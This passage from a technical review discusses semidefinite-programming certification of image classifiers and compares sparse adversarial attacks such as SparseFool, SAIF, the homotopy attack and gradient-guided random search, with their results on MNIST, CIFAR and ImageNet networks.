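Ueda and colleagues conclude that these bounds do more harm than good, since dropping them barely changed the SDP's optimal value. This is hard to reconcile with earlier experiments, where the 2018 SDP certified almost nothing without the bounds, and the low-rank version of Chiu and Zhang became looser than an LP on a network with nine hidden layers. If an SDP's bound is too loose, it is useless as a certificate even when the solver finishes. The results probably differ because Ueda and colleagues could compare values only where every method had finished, which excluded nearly all the deep networks, and because their networks had very narrow layers.

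The 2019 attack doesn't have this problem, because its SDP limits the lengths of the vectors but never forces a vector to be zero. One can make the vectors perpendicular to one another, give each a small positive length, and set the slack variables high enough. The table of inner products is then diagonal with positive entries, so all its eigenvalues are positive. An attack on deeper networks that used the constraints from 2018 would lose this advantage.

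### More classes, and checking only pairs

A separate SDP for each wrong class is tolerable for ten digits but not for hundreds of classes. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) combines them into one. It adds a variable for each wrong class, which is 1 for the class with the largest margin and 0 for the others, and maximises the sum of the margins weighted by these variables. The relaxation then allows fractions. To save time, the method also removes hidden units that stay on for every perturbation, since such a unit is just a linear function of the layer before. The main comparison is with an older SDP that handles one class at a time and splits the matrix into smaller ones for neighbouring layers:

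| Network | Radius | One SDP for all classes | One SDP per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 25 of 96 certified, 5,896 s | 41 of 96 certified, 559 s |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 71 of 100 certified, 5,054 s | 56 of 100 certified, 906 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 121 of 139 certified, 2,091 s | 72,136 s for a single image |

The combined SDP is slower than nine separate ones with ten classes, but with 100 classes it takes 35 minutes instead of 20 hours. The CIFAR-100 result is otherwise modest, since the network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly and the radius is a quarter of one grey level.

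This SDP would suit an attack. The class variables in a combined solution would indicate the most promising class to target, whereas the 2019 script always targets the runner-up. The solver also returns the vectors for the pixels, so they could be rounded, though the paper uses only the bound.

In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) avoid the large matrix by constraining only pairs of variables. They select the pairs that seem to matter most and require the 2 × 2 matrix for each pair to have no negative eigenvalues. For a pair with squares ξ and ζ and product η, this means η² ≤ ξζ, a second-order cone constraint, which solvers can handle much faster than a full SDP.

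Checking pairs alone would be too weak. In the toy problem, it would allow the impossible matrix from before, with −1 in every off-diagonal entry, and g would reach 3. So Maleki and colleagues also add linear limits on each product, which follow from the ranges of its two factors. For a and b between −1 and 1, one of these limits is ab ≥ −a − b − 1. It gives g ≤ 1, which is the true maximum and tighter than the plain SDP's bound of 3/2. This rarely happens in larger problems, and an SDP with the same linear limits is always at least as tight as the cone version. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the cone relaxation certified more images than an LP and was competitive with α,β-CROWN.

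Its solution includes a value for every pixel, and one can test these values directly as a candidate image. But it includes only some of the products between pixels, which isn't enough to generate the correlated noise of the 2019 attack.

A second idea from the same work would be easier to adapt to attacks. For each wrong class, Maleki and colleagues run a fast verifier first and use a slower one only if the class is still uncertified. On a fully connected MNIST network, this certified as many images as running the SDP every time and cut the average time by up to 86%. An attacker could likewise skip the SDP for any class that a fast bound has already ruled out.

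## What do sparse targeted perturbations show about a network's weaknesses?

Besides counting successes, Awasthi and colleagues compared the perturbed images by eye. They published six examples at a radius of 0.3, three on which PGD had failed and three on which it had succeeded. Each example shows the original image beside the results of both attacks. They concluded that the SDP attack, unlike PGD, "often produces sparse targeted perturbations". They don't report how many pixels changed, and they didn't test why the two attacks might differ. They also don't say whether "targeted" means aimed at one wrong class or concentrated on particular strokes of the digit.

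It isn't obvious why this attack should produce sparse perturbations, so their sparsity may not show that the network depends too heavily on a few pixels.

### Why a sparse result is surprising

A per-pixel limit restricts how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels can change. For a linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.01 and a radius of 0.3, changing every pixel raises the attack margin by 2.35, while changing only 50 raises it by 0.15. The best attack therefore changes every pixel with a nonzero weight. Attacks on real networks do much the same. In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) found that AutoAttack changed about 98% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and that their own attack changed all of them once they removed its limit on the number of pixels.

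A sparse perturbation can succeed because an attack only needs a positive margin, not the largest possible one. If the linear classifier starts at a margin of −0.5 and each changed pixel adds 0.003, changing 167 of the 784 pixels is enough. Neither PGD nor the SDP attack has a step that removes the unnecessary changes to the other 617.

### Possible causes

Nobody has tested any of the explanations below, so they are all hypotheses.

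**Short pixel vectors.** Rounding adds little noise to a pixel whose vector in the SDP solution is short, so a solution with many short vectors would give a sparse perturbation. In an exact solution, however, every pixel with a nonzero weight into some raising unit has a vector of full length. If such a pixel's vector were shorter than the SDP allows, it could be lengthened in a direction perpendicular to all the vectors in the solution. Its component along u₀ would stay the same, so the lowering units would be unaffected. But the input vector of every raising unit connected to that pixel would get longer, which would increase the unit's output and raise the objective above its supposed maximum. Short vectors for these pixels could therefore only come from a solver that stopped early.

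Rounding can turn vectors of equal length into very unequal pixel changes, because the published formula amplifies only the part perpendicular to u₀. In the shrunken box of radius 0.021, a pixel whose vector lies on the line through u₀ changes by at most 0.021, about five grey levels out of 255, which is practically invisible. With ε = 0.1, a pixel whose vector is perpendicular to u₀ typically changes by 0.21. The visible pixels would then be those for which the SDP did not determine a direction, so they would reveal more about the relaxation than about the network.

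The released script amplifies both parts equally, so every full-length vector gives changes of the same typical size. A single draw could still look sparser than a PGD image. At the script's largest noise scale, only about 10% of the pixels change by more than 0.25, whereas PGD tends to change pixels by the full 0.3 allowed. The smallest scales would give dense images. Awasthi and colleagues don't say which scales produced their six images.

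Adversarial training may make a network depend on only a few pixels. For a linear classifier, it penalises the sum of the absolute weights, because that sum determines how much the strongest attack can gain. Statisticians use the same penalty because it sets many weights to exactly zero. Deep networks similarly tend to ignore features that don't help to tell the classes apart, and Modas (2022) finds in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that adversarial training uses this tendency to make them robust. But a feature can spread over many pixels, so this finding doesn't imply that only a few pixels matter.

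Even if most weights were zero, the SDP attack might still change pixels that don't affect the network's output. The vectors for these pixels don't affect the SDP's objective, so they can have any length the constraints allow. An interior-point solver stays away from the limits unless the objective pushes it there, so these vectors would end up with a substantial length, and rounding would add noise to the pixels.

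Most of an MNIST image is black, and clipping cancels any change that would make a black pixel darker. If the attack chose directions at random, about half of the background would stay unchanged. But PGD clips its images too, so clipping alone can't explain a difference between the two attacks.

Unlike PGD, the SDP attack targets only the runner-up class. Turning a 4 into a 9 mainly requires closing the top of the digit, so targeting only the 9 could concentrate the large changes there. In the linear case, however, even the best targeted attack changes every pixel whose weights differ between the two classes.

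The first thing to do would be to count. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, use a measure of sparsity that doesn't need a threshold for what counts as a change. They divide the sum of the absolute changes by the perturbation's Euclidean length. If k pixels all change by the same amount, this gives √k, so it is 28 for all 784 MNIST pixels and about 7 for 50 of them. Independent Gaussian changes to all 784 pixels give about 22. Computing this number for both attacks on the 297 PGD-pass images that both attacks broke would show whether there is a difference to explain. After that, each hypothesis has its own test:

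| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Short pixel vectors | Save the vector lengths, which the script already computes |
| Rounding | Replace the SDP's vectors with random ones of the same length and round them as before |
| Few weights that matter | Repeat the attack on a normally trained network with the same layers |
| Black pixels | Count the changed pixels before and after clipping, for both attacks |
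| The aim at one class | Run PGD on the runner-up's margin alone |

It would also help to undo the changes in each successful image one at a time, starting with the smallest, until the network classifies it correctly again. If the attack still works with only the most visible changes left, those pixels are enough to cause the misclassification. If it fails early, the attack also depends on the small changes, so the perturbation is less sparse than it looked.

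### Attacks that seek sparsity

Other researchers have built attacks to change as few pixels as possible. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard in general, so these attacks all approximate it.

SparseFool, by Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), treats the decision boundary as locally flat. It first uses an older attack to find a nearby point on the boundary, and computes there how strongly each pixel affects the margin. Then it changes the pixel with the strongest effect, as far as it needs to or as far as the pixel range allows, and moves to the next strongest. Suppose the margin is −0.5 and the two largest weights are 0.4 and 0.3. Changing the first pixel from black to white raises the margin to −0.1, and changing the second by a third as much brings it to zero. If the network still gives the right answer because the real boundary curves away, SparseFool computes a new flat approximation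 and continues from the current image.

On MNIST, SparseFool fooled a small convolutional network on 99.9% of the images and changed a median of 1.66% of the pixels, or 13 out of 784. On four ImageNet networks, it needed between 0.14% and 0.29% of the pixels. As a control, Modas and colleagues set the same number of randomly chosen pixel values to their minimum or maximum, which fooled the same networks only 10% to 18% of the time. They also found that sparse attacks have to stay within the valid pixel range from the start. A simpler method fooled one network almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but clipping the values to the valid range reduced its success rate to 13%, because the whole perturbation was concentrated in so few pixels.

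The homotopy attack in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) also limits the size of each change. It minimises the classification loss for a chosen target class plus a penalty for every colour value it changes. The penalty starts so high that nothing changes, then falls in stages, each starting from the previous solution. A cap on the number of newly changed values at each stage stops the perturbation from suddenly becoming dense. If the changes stay well below the size limit, the attack is probably stuck, so it improves the values it has already changed before changing more.

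With changes limited to 0.05 per colour value, this attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10 it changed an average of 165 of the 3,072 values, compared with 289 for the best earlier method. The average was 110 when the target was the easiest wrong class and 234 when it was the hardest. On ImageNet the attack changed about 1% of the values when it targeted a chosen class, and 0.14% when any wrong class would do.

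SAIF represents the perturbation as the product of a mask and a set of changes. The mask has an entry between 0 and 1 for every colour value and limits how many values the attack changes. At each step, SAIF uses the gradient to find the k mask entries that look most useful and the best direction for every change, then moves the mask and the changes slightly towards that choice.

With no limit on the size of the changes, SAIF moved 84% of ImageNet photographs to a randomly chosen class by changing 200 of their 268,203 colour values. With a limit of 10 grey levels, 2,000 values were enough for only 45% of the photographs, and it took 5,000 to fool the network on all of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoAdversary*, show the same trade-off on one image, where a tighter limit raised the share of changed values from 0.15% to 4.36%. (Imtiaz and colleagues also report that the homotopy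 attack never succeeded on one of their two networks, at any setting. It worked well on the other, so the failure probably comes from their setup.)

The strongest attack at the end of 2026 is a random search that uses gradients only for suggestions. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) calls it Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It keeps a fixed number of changed pixels and swaps some of them at each step:

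1. Draw new pixels at random, with better odds for those that the gradient ranks highly.
2. Draw pixels to restore in the same way, but follow the gradient's ranking more closely, because it is more reliable for pixels that the attack has already changed.
3. Set each new pixel to an extreme colour, using the sign of the gradient in each channel.
4. Run the network, and keep the swap only if the attack has moved closer to success.

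Pixels from rejected swaps stay out of the draw until the attack accepts a swap.

Step 4 matters most. Without it, networks kept 9 to 29 percentage points more accuracy under GRS. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to a pixel, so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as black to white. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet networks, it was close to zero or negative.

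The usual test had been sparse-AutoAttack, which combines two gradient attacks with a random search. GRS matched it to within one point or beat it in 17 of 18 test settings, and ran about four times as fast on CIFAR-10. The 2025 attack σ-zero left the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks with 19% to 37% accuracy, while GRS left them with 3% to 12%.

### Does robustness to small changes carry over?

Most robust networks are trained against small changes to every pixel. Modas and colleagues tested whether such training also protects against large changes to a few pixels, using an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The SparseFool attack had to change 2.44% of an image's pixels to fool this network, compared with 1.27% for a normally trained network of the same design. They call the improvement slight, although the attack needed almost twice as many pixels.

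The networks tested in 2026 are much stronger, but the result is similar. Here GRS may give each chosen pixel any colour:

| Network | Trained against | Pixels changed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network | nothing | 5 of 1,024 | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, same network | nothing | 10 of 1,024 | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, five networks | small changes to all pixels | 20 of 1,024 | 3.1% to 8.5% |
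| CIFAR-10, four networks | Euclidean perturbations | 20 of 1,024 | 6.4% to 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two networks | large changes to few pixels | 20 of 1,024 | 34.8% and 58.0% |
| ImageNet, one network | nothing | 50 of 50,176 | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, four networks | small changes to all pixels | 50 of 50,176 | 4.0% to 26.4% |

Training against small changes helps on CIFAR-10. One of the five networks trained this way has the same architecture as the normally trained network, and its accuracy with 20 pixels changed is about the same as the normally trained network's with 5 changed. But changing 2% of the pixels still defeats all five on more than 90% of images. On ImageNet, the benefit can disappear. With 20 pixels changed, a normally trained ResNet-50 kept 17.2% accuracy, and two robust versions kept 20.3% and 16.9%.

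Two linear classifiers show how a network can gain one kind of robustness and lose the other. One has 784 weights of 0.01, and the other has 20 weights of 0.1, with the rest set to zero.

| Classifier | Margin gained by changing every pixel by 0.3 | Margin gained by changing 4 pixels by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 784 weights of 0.01 | 2.35 | 0.04 |
| 20 weights of 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Training against small changes favours the classifier with 20 weights, because the sum of its weights is smaller. It is about four times as robust to those changes, but ten times as sensitive to changes in four well-chosen pixels. Real networks are less extreme, as the CIFAR-10 results show, but training that limits only the size of each change creates the same incentive. For example, the MNIST network that Croce and colleagues attacked is robust to small changes to every pixel but not to Euclidean perturbations.

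Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to the perturbations used in training. Attacks under different limits produce different patterns, and training on one kind of pattern doesn't necessarily help against another. As evidence, they tested two networks, one trained on perturbations limited by Euclidean distance and the other on perturbations limited by a measure of perceived similarity. Both dropped to 0% accuracy under an attack that limited the sum of all changes to 1,200. This is weak evidence because 1,200 is a very loose limit. In their measurements on a network trained with perceived similarity, a sum of about 400 was typically enough to cause a misclassification.

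Training against one kind of perturbation does not carry over to others, but training on several kinds, including sparser ones, makes sparse attacks harder. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on perturbations under a range of limits, from a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, which usually favours sparse perturbations, to a limit on their Euclidean length. After this training, attacks limited by the sum had to change a larger share of the pixels, and on some transformer networks almost the whole image.

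### What the changed pixels reveal

A successful sparse attack proves only that changing particular pixels in a particular way, with all the others fixed, changes the network's prediction. In the random control for SparseFool, changing the same number of randomly chosen pixels usually has no effect, which shows that the choice of pixels also matters.

These may not be the pixels on which the decision normally depends. A different set might work equally well, and a pixel can have a strong effect at an extreme colour that never occurs in ordinary images. Modas and colleagues observed that the changes to ImageNet photographs of animals clustered around the head, but not consistently on any single feature, such as the eyes or ears. In some CIFAR-10 images, the changes seemed to draw parts of the wrong class, such as antlers when the network misclassified the image as a deer. Like the observation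 from 2019, these are impressions from looking at pictures.

The changes also depend on the network. When Modas and colleagues tested SparseFool's images on a network other than the one attacked, between 8% and 28% still worked. Most of the weak spots are therefore specific to the trained network rather than the photograph. The target class matters too. Imtiaz and colleagues noticed that changing the label from one animal to another mostly altered the face, while changing it from an animal to an object mostly altered the body.

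They also tried to measure the overlap between the changed pixels and the object in the picture. SAIF scored 0.126 and the three other attacks at most 0.006. But the score divides the number of changed pixels inside the object by something at least as large as the object, so it rises with the number of changed pixels. For an object that fills half the picture, an attack that changes 2,000 colour values can't score above 0.015, even if they all lie on the object. The score therefore can't distinguish an attack that picks relevant pixels from one that changes more pixels.

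Zhu and colleagues found that their attack on individual pixels changed some outside the object in some images. When they made the attack change whole blocks of pixels instead, the blocks mostly covered the object. The network and task were the same, so where the network appeared weak depended on how the attack defined sparsity.

### How much of the pattern comes from the attack?

Liang and colleagues attacked the same network on 500 ImageNet photographs with different combinations of distance measure, loss and solver, and computed the sparsity of every perturbation. The distance measure had the largest effect. Limiting the sum of the changes gave the sparsest perturbations, and limiting each pixel's change gave the densest. But even with the same distance measure and loss, APGD and their own general-purpose solver produced visibly different sparsity distributions. Switching from cross-entropy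 to the margin loss also changed the distributions, more for their solver than for APGD.

Their explanation is that most attacks are allowed much larger perturbations than they need. If the smallest perturbation that fools the network is well within the limit, infinitely many others also succeed, some sparse and some dense. Which one an attack finds depends on its starting point and search method.

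Duhme and colleagues used one algorithm for the limit on the sum of the changes and another for a limit with an exponent of 1.01 instead of 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, the two measures of a perturbation's size differ by at most about 8%, so the attacks solve almost the same problem. Yet on most networks, the algorithm for the exact sum changed noticeably more pixels. Sparsity also peaked at an exponent of about 1.3 rather than 1, which they attribute mainly to the switch between algorithms.

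The choice of attack can also change how vulnerable a network appears. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), a CIFAR-100 network trained against sparse perturbations classified 67.0% of unaltered images correctly. When attacks could change ten pixels, SAIF reduced its accuracy to 60.9%, while a random search that uses no gradients reduced it to 41.6%. SAIF therefore missed most of the correctly classified images that a ten-pixel change could make the network misclassify.

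The same problem affects the six images from 2019. If PGD also broke an image, many different perturbations probably succeed on it, so the one that the SDP attack returned reflects the attack's rounding and choice of class as well as the network. If PGD failed, fewer perturbations probably succeed, and a sparse one would be better evidence of a real weak spot. Awasthi and colleagues saw similarly sparse perturbations in both groups, which weakly suggests that the sparsity came from the attack, but each group had only three images.
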